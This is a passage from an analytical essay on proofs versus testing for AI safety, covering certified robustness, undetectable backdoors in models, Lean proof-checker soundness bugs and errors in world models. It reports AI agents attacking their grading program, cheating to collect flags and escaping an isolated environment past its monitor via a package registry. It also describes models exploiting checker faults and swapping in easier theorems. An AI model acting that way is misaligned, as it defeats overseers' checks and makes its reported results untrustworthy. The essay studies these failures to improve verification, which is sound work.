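### A guarantee made from samples

Random sampling can also resist an attacker when combined with a theorem. In *randomised smoothing*, the system runs the network on thousands of copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The standard reference is Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

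Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If p is above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of a bell curve below it. The theorem works because moving the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't swing very far, whatever the network does.

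The system has to estimate p by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/N bound puts p at 0.9997 or more with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, no change smaller than about 1.7 can alter the answer. An attacker who can try many pictures would soon exploit a 5% chance of error, but reducing that chance to one in a million shrinks the guaranteed distance only to about 1.5.

Sampling works here because the defender's system draws the noise itself, so the noise has exactly the distribution that the calculation assumes. The attacker chooses the picture, but the theorem covers every picture within the guaranteed distance. Brau and colleagues mention two drawbacks, which are that the method takes a lot of computation for each picture and that the guarantee remains probabilistic.

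### An input that testers can't generate

The attackers so far have looked for weaknesses that training left by accident, but a dishonest developer can plant one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a network to decide on loan applications. The firm wants to sell its own customers a way to get any loan approved.

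It can do this with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures for messages, and a public key, which only checks them. The firm adds a mechanism to the network that checks whether one part of each application is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the mechanism overrides the network and approves the loan. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly as it would have without the mechanism. The firm's customers need only change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for.

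Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that without the secret key no feasible computation can find even one application on which the altered network and the original differ. This applies to both random testing and directed search, even by an AI system. If one application in 2¹²⁸ triggers the mechanism, a computer that tries a hundred million a second would need about 10²³ years to find one at random. Directing the search doesn't help, because the mechanism reacts to a nearly valid signature in the same way as to a random one. Even testers who read the network's code and notice the mechanism can't produce an application that triggers it.

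The 3/N bound still holds for this network. On random applications, the mechanism would practically never approve a loan by mistake, so it would pose little risk to a bank whose applicants had never heard of the firm. Black-box tests, which only look at inputs and outputs, can show how a network behaves on inputs like those tested, but they can't rule out a triggering input that only someone else knows how to make.

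A proof requirement does keep this network out. Suppose the specification is that no small change to an application may turn a refusal into an approval. The altered network violates this specification, so there is no sound proof that it complies, and the bank can reject it for lacking one without having to find the trigger. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such a rule to drug regulation, under which a company has to demonstrate a drug's safety before selling it.

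An honest firm may not be able to produce a proof either. For two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that no feasible analysis can detect, even with access to all the weights and the training data. According to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), this stronger result covers only very specific training algorithms. If a fast program could examine any network and output either "robust" or "don't know", and was never wrong when it output "robust", it would have to output "don't know" for a network with such a backdoor. Because it couldn't distinguish that network from an honest one, it would also have to output "don't know" for honest networks almost every time, even if they were perfectly robust.

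Requiring a proof therefore makes the developer do the work, but it doesn't give anyone a general way to clear a network that arrives without a proof. An honest developer has the advantage of being able to plan ahead, as the builders of the networks with a known L did by choosing a design that makes the proof easy. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that this will work for the most powerful systems. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, and propose using the networks to discover algorithms that other AI systems would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof attached.

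The bank could instead ask the firm to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. But in the strongest version of the attack, the firm does that and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from, so the bank would have to supply those or have a trusted procedure generate them. Such a proof also doesn't help a bank that is paying for the firm's expertise, because it then has no agreed program to check the firm's work against. The bank could also train the network a little more after delivery, but this may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that further training by the usual method leaves unchanged.

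Randomised smoothing is more promising, because its theorem assumes nothing about the network underneath. The bank could run the network on noisy copies of each application and take the majority answer. A small enough edit to the application would not change the majority answer, even if a malicious builder had planted a backdoor, so the bank would not need to find out whether there was one. But too much noise makes the answers worse, and a firm that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger that requires a larger edit than the theorem covers.

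### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, argues that testing can't establish the safety of a system that powerful adversaries will attack, because its statistical reliability makes no difference to them. His argument has five premises:

1. Test results bound the chance of failure in use only if the inputs in use come from roughly the same distribution as the inputs in the tests.
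2. An adversary doesn't draw inputs from that distribution, but looks for the odd ones on which the system fails.
3. If there are such inputs, capable adversaries will find them. Few people have the skill today, but AI systems will make it widely available.
4. A proof can cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries, including the odd ones.
5. A system that really is safe has a proof of its safety.

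He concludes that critical systems will need proofs before anyone deploys them among powerful AIs. He still thinks testing is useful during development and can be enough for a system that nobody attacks and whose faults people can fix as they appear.

The first premise follows from how the bounds work, and the second is more or less the definition of an adversary. For the third, Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities and exploit them. The history of image classifiers gives this some support. The planted signature is an exception, because no adversary can find a valid one by searching. The bank is still at risk, though, because the one adversary who matters already has the key. A safer version of the third premise is that adversaries will find the dangerous inputs or already know them.

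The fifth premise is too strong. Omohundro bases it on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof for a safe program whose safety doesn't follow from the axioms in use. The argument doesn't need this premise if engineers plan for a proof from the beginning, which Omohundro recommends, as do Kang and Kim.

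The fourth premise requires the attacker's options to be inside the world model. The proof about the repaired keypad covers every possible sequence of presses, whether they come from a child or a superintelligence. It doesn't cover someone who takes off the back panel, because the model has no back panel. Similarly, a proof about changes of size 0.14 to a picture doesn't limit what an attacker can do with larger ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "specified class", because a person has to write down what the class can do, and the proof covers all of that but nothing more.

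## What can an optimiser exploit once a proof is required?

If a company demands a proof but still trains a million candidates and keeps the top scorer, the optimisation pressure remains and now favours any policy that scores well and gets a proof accepted, even if the proof is worthless. Attackers adjust in the same way, looking for an unproved assumption that the proof relies on instead of an untested input.

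### What the proof relies on

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe:

- The proof checker is sound, so whatever it accepts really is a proof.
- The axioms are consistent, so nobody can derive a contradiction from them.
- The specification captures what people mean by safety.
- The deployed system can't do anything that its mathematical model can't do.

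The proof itself establishes none of these. The axioms are the least worrying. Suppose someone proves that a policy never does harm in the model, when it does. Then some run ends in harm, and tracing that run is a finite calculation, which anyone can turn into a proof, from the same axioms, that harm occurs. The axioms would then prove both that harm occurs and that it never does, so if they are consistent, they can't yield a false proof of this kind. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this remains a matter of trust. But every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, and Kang and Kim note that it has had a century of study.

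Three of the conditions have a counterpart in simulation testing:

| Target | How it fails with a proof | How it fails with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Accepts something that isn't a proof | The scoring program passes a harmful run |
| Axioms | Contradict each other | No counterpart |
| Specification | Allows something harmful | The same |
| World model | Misdescribes the system or its surroundings | The same |

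Kang and Kim report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already attacked the program that graded their work.

### A false disproof

The best recent evidence about attacks on proof checkers comes from Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step, so most of Lean's other code can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. But anyone who can use a fault in the kernel to prove one contradiction can prove anything, including that a dangerous policy is safe.

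On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault of this kind in version 4.32.1. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean lets users extend the language with programs that run while it processes a file, and a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept a bad proof. The developers pointed out that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs from people who may be dishonest, they recommend a separate tool, comparator, which this fault didn't affect.

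Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the apparent disproof with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

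The developers' post-mortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to parameters that the kernel failed to check. In Lean, people define a new type of object by listing the ways to construct one. A definition can have a parameter that none of those ways uses. When one definition appeared inside another, the kernel generated an auxiliary version without the unused parameters, so it never checked what someone had put there, even if it made no sense. Lean normally catches such nonsense before it gets to the kernel, but the definition in the disproof went to the kernel directly.

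Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated fault, a missing check on the type name in one kind of expression. The false proof hid an expression there that the old nanoda let through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix within an hour of his report and released version 4.32.2 the same day. According to Lean's notes (2026) on that version, the fault could be exploited even through comparator. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, then used the fault to prove that 0 = 1 on an older version with the strictest checking turned on. He quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as expecting more of this because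 "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

More did follow. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed three further soundness faults, and Lean's notes (2026) state that one of them could get past comparator. In September, version 4.34.0 closed another three routes to a contradiction. According to Lean's notes (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models:

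- The kernel stored pairs of expressions that it had found to be equal, and chained them: if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. But the kernel's own test for equality misses some true equalities, so chaining could give a different answer from testing directly. The result then depended on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this.
- The kernel has to treat proofs differently from ordinary data. With certain malformed expressions, it skipped the check that keeps them apart.
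- Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory, using a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion references, the counter overflowed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of a contradiction.

All three need deliberately constructed input. People who check only their own honest work would be very unlikely to trigger them, so many years of such use would reveal little about how well the kernel resists someone trying to fool it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

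### Several checkers at once

One defence is to keep the kernel small enough for people to read in full. Another is to run each proof through several checkers written by different people. Besides nanoda, Lean users have lean4lean, whose developers are trying to prove it correct. The record of 2026 shows how well agreement between checkers would have worked:

| Fault | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
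|---|---|---|---|
| Unused parameters | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it in a week-old version, since fixed | Shared the fault |
| Chained equalities | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |
| Proofs treated as data | Accepted | Accepted | Believed to be unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | Accepted | Unaffected | Not reported |

Brossard concluded from the Collatz case that rechecking with an independent checker had not been enough, but Lean's developers concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because the attack needed two separate faults. The September faults weaken the developers' argument. Lean's kernel and nanoda contained the same mistake, so the attacker got one false proof through both without needing a separate trick for each.

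Checkers are likely to share faults where the task is hard, as Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program did, and even more likely to when one is adapted from another. Lean4lean inherited the July fault because its developers had based that part on Lean's own kernel. Still, for every fault in the table, the current version of at least one checker appears to reject the false proof. Requiring all three to agree would make an attack considerably harder, but their faults aren't independent, so the chance of all three failing can't be calculated by multiplying their failure rates.

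Proving the checker itself correct would go further. Kumar co-authored Candle, a verified checker that his new company uses, so he had a commercial reason to discredit an unverified one. A proof of the checker's correctness also needs a checker, a correct account of what the axioms allow, and a computer that runs the program properly. The overflowing counter was a fault in Lean's memory management, which a purely mathematical description of the kernel could easily leave out.

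### Why a checker fault is easier to repair than an untested state

A proof checker is also a program and can contain an untested case, so requiring a proof may only move the problem from one program to another.

Requiring a proof moves the problem from untested states to faults in the proof checker, which is an improvement because the checker stays the same from one policy to the next. Each policy has its own untested states, so a tester has to start again with every new one. If a hundred companies submit proofs about a thousand policies, they all rely on the same few programs, so everyone has a reason to look for faults in them, and each repair helps every user.

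Proofs can also be rechecked once the kernel is fixed, and Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to do this. A proof that didn't exploit the fault will almost always pass again, while one that did will fail. If the fault was in a scoring program, testers can similarly rescore their saved runs, but this won't show what the policy does in states that the runs never visited.

Rechecking comes too late if the company has already installed the policy. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a $256 bet between Max, who works on formal methods and cybersecurity, and Thomas, who writes tools for Lean. They bet on whether, within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, with the flaw taking 48 hours or more to come to light even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the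 proof.

Both of them expect more soundness faults. Max is betting that a false proof will last that long, because AI companies have good reason to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. This kind of training regularly produces models that cheat, and all its optimisation pressure would fall on the kernel. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their soundness faults because someone asked them to or because training rewarded cheating.

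Thomas replies that such tricks tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Comparator also reduces a suspicious proof to a file of definitions and expressions that can't run code, so experts can study it safely. That is an advantage over watching a live system for signs of misbehaviour. But it helps only if someone studies the file, and a company that installs each policy as soon as its proof passes leaves no time for that.

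### Proving the wrong statement

A perfect checker still accepts a correct proof of a useless statement. For example, one can prove that the counter in the original, dangerous keypad lock never reaches 20 in any run that starts at both 0 and 1. The statement is true because no run starts at two values at once.

AI systems do produce proofs like this. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace the statement they should prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions proofs that look believable only because of inconsistent variables placed before the theorem, but calls such technical tricks rare so far. Neither counted cases, so their remarks show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

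The July agents are a clearer example of meeting a condition without serving its purpose, although no proof was involved. Each had to break into a target and collect a *flag*, a piece of text that serves as evidence of success. According to OpenAI's report, as Kang and Kim relate it, most of the agents had already got their flags by cheating. A proof that an agent had submitted the right flag would have been valid, but it would not have shown whether the agent had done the task.

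People can block the crudest exploit by writing the statement themselves and letting the AI system supply only the proof. Comparator enforces this by checking the submitted theorem against a trusted file. The trusted file and the definitions it uses can still contain mistakes. OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue of AI-generated mathematics includes many proofs in Lean, but Kang and Kim point out that it lists their review status as unchecked. Someone still has to read the definitions to check whether the formal theorems mean what mathematicians think they mean.

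Harm, unlike most mathematical terms, has no agreed definition, so a safety specification has to supply one, and an optimiser can exploit any kind of harm that the definition omits. Bak and Tran's drone model, for example, checks the distance between aircraft once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on at full speed and the timing is random, a check detects them in the danger zone only about 42% of the time.

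Bak and Tran's networks weren't trained against this check, so there is no reason to think they exploit it. But new networks trained to keep the drone's detours short while passing every check could learn to adjust the timing slightly, so that the drone always flies straight through the danger zone between two checks. An exhaustive proof that the aircraft are at least 500 feet apart at each check would still hold, and 300 million simulations scored the same way would also miss the violation.

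Ordinary software has the same problem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing found a denial-of-service vulnerability that the specification had not ruled out. It also found a memory error outside the verified code, in the *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

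### Policies that profit from a wrong model

The memory error in the runtime was a gap between the model and the machine, and training can find such gaps without anyone intending it to. In one often-told case, a program was learning to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier. An overflow error in the simulator made crashing into the deck at very high speed count as a good landing, so the program learned to crash, which few human engineers would have thought to try.

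Learned world models have errors of this kind too. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. The agent practised entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, and it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in the imitation but not in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the network's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't rely on a precise mistake.

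A small example shows why optimisation is so good at finding errors. A delivery car can cross a city by any of 100 identical routes, each with one sharp bend. The car will skid on any bend if it goes faster than 30 km/h, but the map that serves as the world model gives a different limit for each one. The map's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. To be safe, the car takes each bend at 10 km/h below the limit on the map.

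If the car picks a route at random, it skids only when the map overstates the limit by more than 10 km/h, which is true of about 2.3% of bends. If a planner chooses the fastest route instead, it picks the bend with the highest limit on the map. Since all the real limits are equal, this is the bend whose limit the map overstates most, and the car now has about a 90% chance of skidding.

A more capable planner makes things worse because it compares more routes, which gives it more map errors to exploit. Among 100 routes, the highest limit on the map is about 12.5 km/h too high on average. Among 10,000 routes on an equally accurate map, it is about 19 km/h too high, and the car is almost certain to skid. Errors that make a bend look more dangerous than it is don't cancel this out, because the planner avoids those bends.

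A proof can't prevent this. The specification requires the car to always stay 10 km/h below the skidding limit, and in the model it does so on every route, including the one where the real car skids. The proof is valid, and a simulation on the same map would give the same answer. If the company required a proof for every route, they would all pass, and the planner would still choose the worst one.

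The company could instead replace each limit on the map with a range wide enough to include the real one, and require safety throughout the range. This is the over-approximation that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. The ranges have to be right for every bend the planner might choose. To be 95% sure that no bend's mapped limit exceeds the real one by more than the safety margin, the company needs a margin of about 16 km/h with 100 routes and 22 km/h with 10,000. These margins make the cars slower, but a proof based on them remains valid whichever route the planner picks, as long as the company has understood the errors in its map.

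### A channel missing from the model

No margin helps if the model leaves something out. The July agents worked in an isolated environment where only the package registry, a server that supplies software components, had internet access. The environment's testers treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages. Kang and Kim explain that someone could also make the real registry send requests to other servers, which was how the agents got out. A valid proof based on the testers' description wouldn't have stopped them.

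An environment like this relies on a monitor that watches the program inside and blocks forbidden actions. Something still has to be proved, because the monitor blocks only what passes through it. Someone has to establish that every way out of the environment does so, and in July the route through the registry bypassed the monitor.

Attackers have found similar gaps in computer hardware. Coopersmith (2026) writes in *Re*, a message on a security mailing list, that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, because processors worked differently from the models people had been using. Max's post about the bet gives another example, Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips by accessing some memory cells so often that the contents of their neighbours change. A model in which reading one cell never affects another leaves this out.

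One way to narrow the gap is to prove things about the program that will run, rather than about a separate model of it. A comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, another LessWrong post, recommends writing software directly in a language such as Lean, which leaves the compiler as the only possible source of mismatch. That removes a large source of error, but the zlib case shows that the remaining error isn't negligible. It also doesn't help with the bends in the road, which aren't software and can't be written in Lean.

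Lean has had such a mismatch in its own code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The company found the fault while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. The fault was in a function that extracts parts of a text, not in the kernel. The September release notes describe two repairs to this function, one of them for a mismatch between its mathematical model and how it actually ran.

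The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. This objection seems too pessimistic about the checker, since a small shared program is much easier to defend than a whole policy. It is much stronger when applied to the world model, because each system needs a new model and more optimisation makes the model's errors more damaging.

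### Would a proof make a bridge safe?

Omohundro faced this objection in a LessWrong discussion of Dickson's (2024) essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that formal proofs need fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology rarely supply. Omohundro pointed to bridges. There are about five million, they rarely collapse, and engineers design them by precise rules about shapes, loads and materials. He proposed writing those rules in Lean and requiring any AI system that designs a bridge to prove that the design follows them.

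Another participant replied that bridge design rules are "absolutely not robust to adversarial optimization". The rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who secretly wanted it to collapse could look for a weakness that the rules don't cover and still prove that the design follows every rule.

This objection is right about the rules, and the problem can arise even when no designer wants a collapse. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1940, had an unusually slender deck, partly to save money. Its designers hadn't foreseen that a moderate wind could twist such a deck until it broke. An AI system that searches millions of designs for the cheapest one that satisfies the rules will tend to find gaps that the rule-writers never considered, because safety features that no rule requires only add to the cost.

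Omohundro answered that he had used bridges only to show that formal methods could match current engineering. Even for bridges, he thought a proof would be an improvement, because anyone could check that a design followed the rules without trusting an expert. He agreed that today's practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and again proposed proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries. One method, *branch and bound*, divides the possible actions into regions, discards each region it can prove safe, and divides the rest further.

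That replaces the design rules with a much stronger specification, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A proof can rule out the saboteur's design only if the model includes the physics that would make that design fail, just as the keypad's model would have to include the back panel.

The discussion then turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it. One participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but engineers can bound the probability of failures, limit the damage and make it harder for adversaries to trigger them. Measured failure rates can supply such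 a bound for a generator that wears out. If someone is trying to cut the power, those rates no longer apply, and the proof has to rely on a model of how they might do it.

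## Do proof and simulation share the same weakness to errors in the model?

Neither a simulation nor a proof would have revealed the wrong speed limits on the delivery car's map or the missing way out of the July agents' environment. A simulator computes each step of a run from the world model's rules, and a proof derives its conclusion from the same rules, both without measuring the world. Suppose two cities share one map that is accurate for only one of them. The simulator and the proof checker give the same results for both cities, so the results don't reveal which city the map gets wrong.

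People sometimes find a mistake in a model because a simulated car drives through a wall or a proof is suspiciously easy. But they recognise the mistake using knowledge from outside the model, such as what they already know about cars and walls.

### How much harm a wrong model can hide

For any given policy, the probabilities of harm in the model and in the world are related as follows:

harm in the world ≤ harm in the model + distance between model and world

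The distance is the *total variation distance*. A collection of runs, such as all those that include a left turn, may have different probabilities in the model and in the world. The distance is the largest such difference over all collections. The harmful runs are one of these collections, so their probability in the world is at most their probability in the model plus the distance.

If a tester simulates a million runs without harm, the probability of harm in the model is at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A proof that this probability is zero lowers the upper bound by 3 in a million and removes the statistical uncertainty.

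| Distance between model and world | Bound on real harm after a million clean runs | Bound on real harm after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010003 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.1 in a million | 0.1 in a million |

If the distance between the model and the real system is 0.01, the proof adds almost nothing over simulation, and any spare time is better spent improving the model. If the distance is one in 10 million, as it might be for well-understood digital logic, the proof's bound is 31 times lower than the simulation's.

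More simulation can close most of that gap. A hundred million clean runs would lower the tester's bound to 0.13 in a million. If the distance is D, about 3/D clean runs bring the tester's bound within a factor of two of the proof's, which is 300 runs for a distance of 0.01. This assumes that the tester fixed the policy in advance and that nobody is choosing the inputs, since optimising either one would invalidate the tester's bound.

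Even a very good model can be at a distance of 0.01 from the world over a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps of the model, the policy is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of one in a million per step and a run of 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes at ten steps a second), this bound is about 99%. Reducing the remaining 1% to one in 10 million would take a model that is wrong only once in 100 billion steps.

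The distance also depends on the policy, because different policies reach different parts of the model. On the map with 100 bends, the model gave every route zero probability of skidding. In reality, a car that picked its route at random skidded 2.3% of the time, so the distance was at least 0.023. For the planner that picked the fastest route on the same map, it was at least 0.9. A distance measured with one policy may not hold for another, especially if the new policy learned to exploit the model's errors while training in it.

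The inequality can greatly overestimate the effect of a model's errors. If a model places every car a centimetre from its real position, the model and the world never produce exactly the same run. The distance in the inequality is then 1, so the inequality rules out nothing, even if the policy always keeps a metre away from other cars. A modeller can fix this by having the model allow every position within a centimetre of the predicted one.

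### Evidence about the model

Estimating the distance requires observations of the world. Suppose an engineer records 300 real runs of the policy, and the model allows every step in them. The 3/N bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of real runs include a step the model doesn't allow. If a proof also shows that no run of the model does harm, then fewer than 1% of real runs do harm, with the same confidence.

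But none of those 300 runs did harm, so they would have shown this without any model or proof. The model is worth having only if people can learn about it without running the policy. For a chip, they can draw on experience with billions of similar transistors, and for a car, they can measure the brakes on an empty track.

Joar Skalse, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, makes the related argument that a situation that is new to the policy need not be new to the world model. His example is a chess program that nobody should be able to beat within a certain number of moves. The developers could ask people to try to beat it and then train it on the games it lost, but it might still lose to a strategy that nobody tried. They could instead train a second network to predict which moves are legal and what they do. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, and the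 developers could use ordinary statistics to put an upper bound on how often the second network is wrong. They could then prove that, under the rules the second network has learned, the chess program can't lose within that number of moves.

The argument works for chess because the rules are the same in a bizarre position as in a familiar one. The laws of motion also stay the same in unfamiliar situations, but people's behaviour doesn't, and a new kind of attack on a package registry is new to both the model and the policy. Skalse also concedes that the program might aim for positions that the second network gets wrong, in which case a low average error is little help. A tester who simulates games under the learned rules benefits from an accurate model just as much as someone who proves a theorem about it.

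### Has the hard part only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs. He sees gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and each gap causes difficulties for formal methods. He therefore objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem. For example, one proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

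Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars rover. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

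Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, which may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets its specification, then presumably no other method can ensure that it does.

This is a good answer to anyone who prefers simulation, because a simulator needs a model too. It is also a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, who would rather work out directly what could go wrong, since that relies on a mental model. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. If the designers of the July environment had written "the registry only delivers packages", it would still have been false, though a reader might have questioned it.

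Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can't threaten humanity until it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible by then. This doesn't seem to follow, because a system planning an attack needs a model that is accurate along only one path to success, while a proof of safety needs one that is accurate along every path to harm.

The LessWrong post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in more detail. It distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, whatever the exact temperature. Such a model can also work without complete data about the starting conditions, data that Dickson thinks will be unavailable for most threats from AI.

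One of the post's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the ball hitting the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. However, a robot can win a match despite losing many points to errors in its model, while a safety specification may not allow even one failure. The post acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on how much the modeled springs differ from the real rubber.

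### When the modeller doesn't know

Simulation is more vulnerable than proof to errors when the model is nondeterministic, as the keypad model was, meaning that it lists possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. A proof covers every listed outcome, so it holds whatever the probabilities are. To run a simulation, the tester has to guess the probabilities, and the results apply to the real world only if those guesses are correct, even when the rest of the model is accurate.

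Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give an example that shows how this works. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under the control of software.) A car is heading for a fixed obstacle. Its brakes slow it down at a rate B, but a disturbance d, such as a slope, can add up to d_max to its acceleration, and d can change from one moment to the next. From a speed of v, the car therefore needs up to

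v² / (2(B − d_max))

metres to stop. The controller may accelerate only if the car would still have more than this distance left at the end of the controller's reaction time. Otherwise it has to brake.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and a disturbance can raise or lower that rate by up to 2. The formula gives a worst-case stopping distance of 33.3 metres, but a faulty controller starts braking only 31 metres from the obstacle. A tester simulates this with a new disturbance every tenth of a second, drawn at random from the whole range. The disturbances mostly cancel out, so the car usually stops within a metre or two of 25 metres. In a million runs, it would almost certainly stop before the obstacle every time.

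On a steep hill that pushes the car forward by 2 all the way down, the same car needs 33.3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The model allows this because the disturbance can stay at its maximum. So no sound proof can show that the faulty controller is safe, even if nobody has thought of hills. Fulton and Platzer add that a safety analysis can't ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%, since it may still occur during a long drive.

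A tester who thought of hills could simulate them, and a directed search would soon find that constant disturbances are the worst. The proof's advantage is that the modeller needs to know only the range of the disturbance, not how it varies within it. If the range is wrong, perhaps because of wet leaves on the road, both methods can pass a car that crashes.

### Proofs about nothing

In other cases, an error in the model does more damage to a proof than to a simulation. If a model's assumptions contradict each other, as when a keypad must start at both 0 and 1, the model has no runs. A proof that no run does harm then succeeds only because there are no runs. Logicians call such a proof *vacuous*.

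The contradiction may affect only part of the model. Fulton and Platzer's notation lets a modeller define a region that the system can't leave while it is moving. They use it to keep the car's speed from falling below zero, since brakes don't push a car backwards. Suppose someone adds the assumption that the car is always at least a metre from the obstacle. No run of the model can then reach the obstacle, so any controller has a valid safety proof, even one that accelerates all the way. In a simulation, the car would freeze at full speed a metre from the obstacle, or the program would stop with an error, and anyone watching would know that something was wrong.

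Simulation doesn't always reveal such mistakes. Some simulators generate random situations and discard those that violate an assumption. With the faulty assumption about the obstacle, such a simulator would discard every crash and report no harmful runs. The tester would notice the mistake only by checking how many runs the simulator had discarded.

Vacuous checks occur in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a small program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo wasn't missing. Instead, after establishing that the message read "Uploaded", it mistakenly checked that the message wasn't empty, so the check would always pass, even if the photo was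 missing.

They found a worse fault in the tools for another system. A build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output, but stopped reading before the line reporting that the prover had crashed. It therefore treated the file as verified whenever the prover crashed, even if the file contained a false claim. The downloadable version came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

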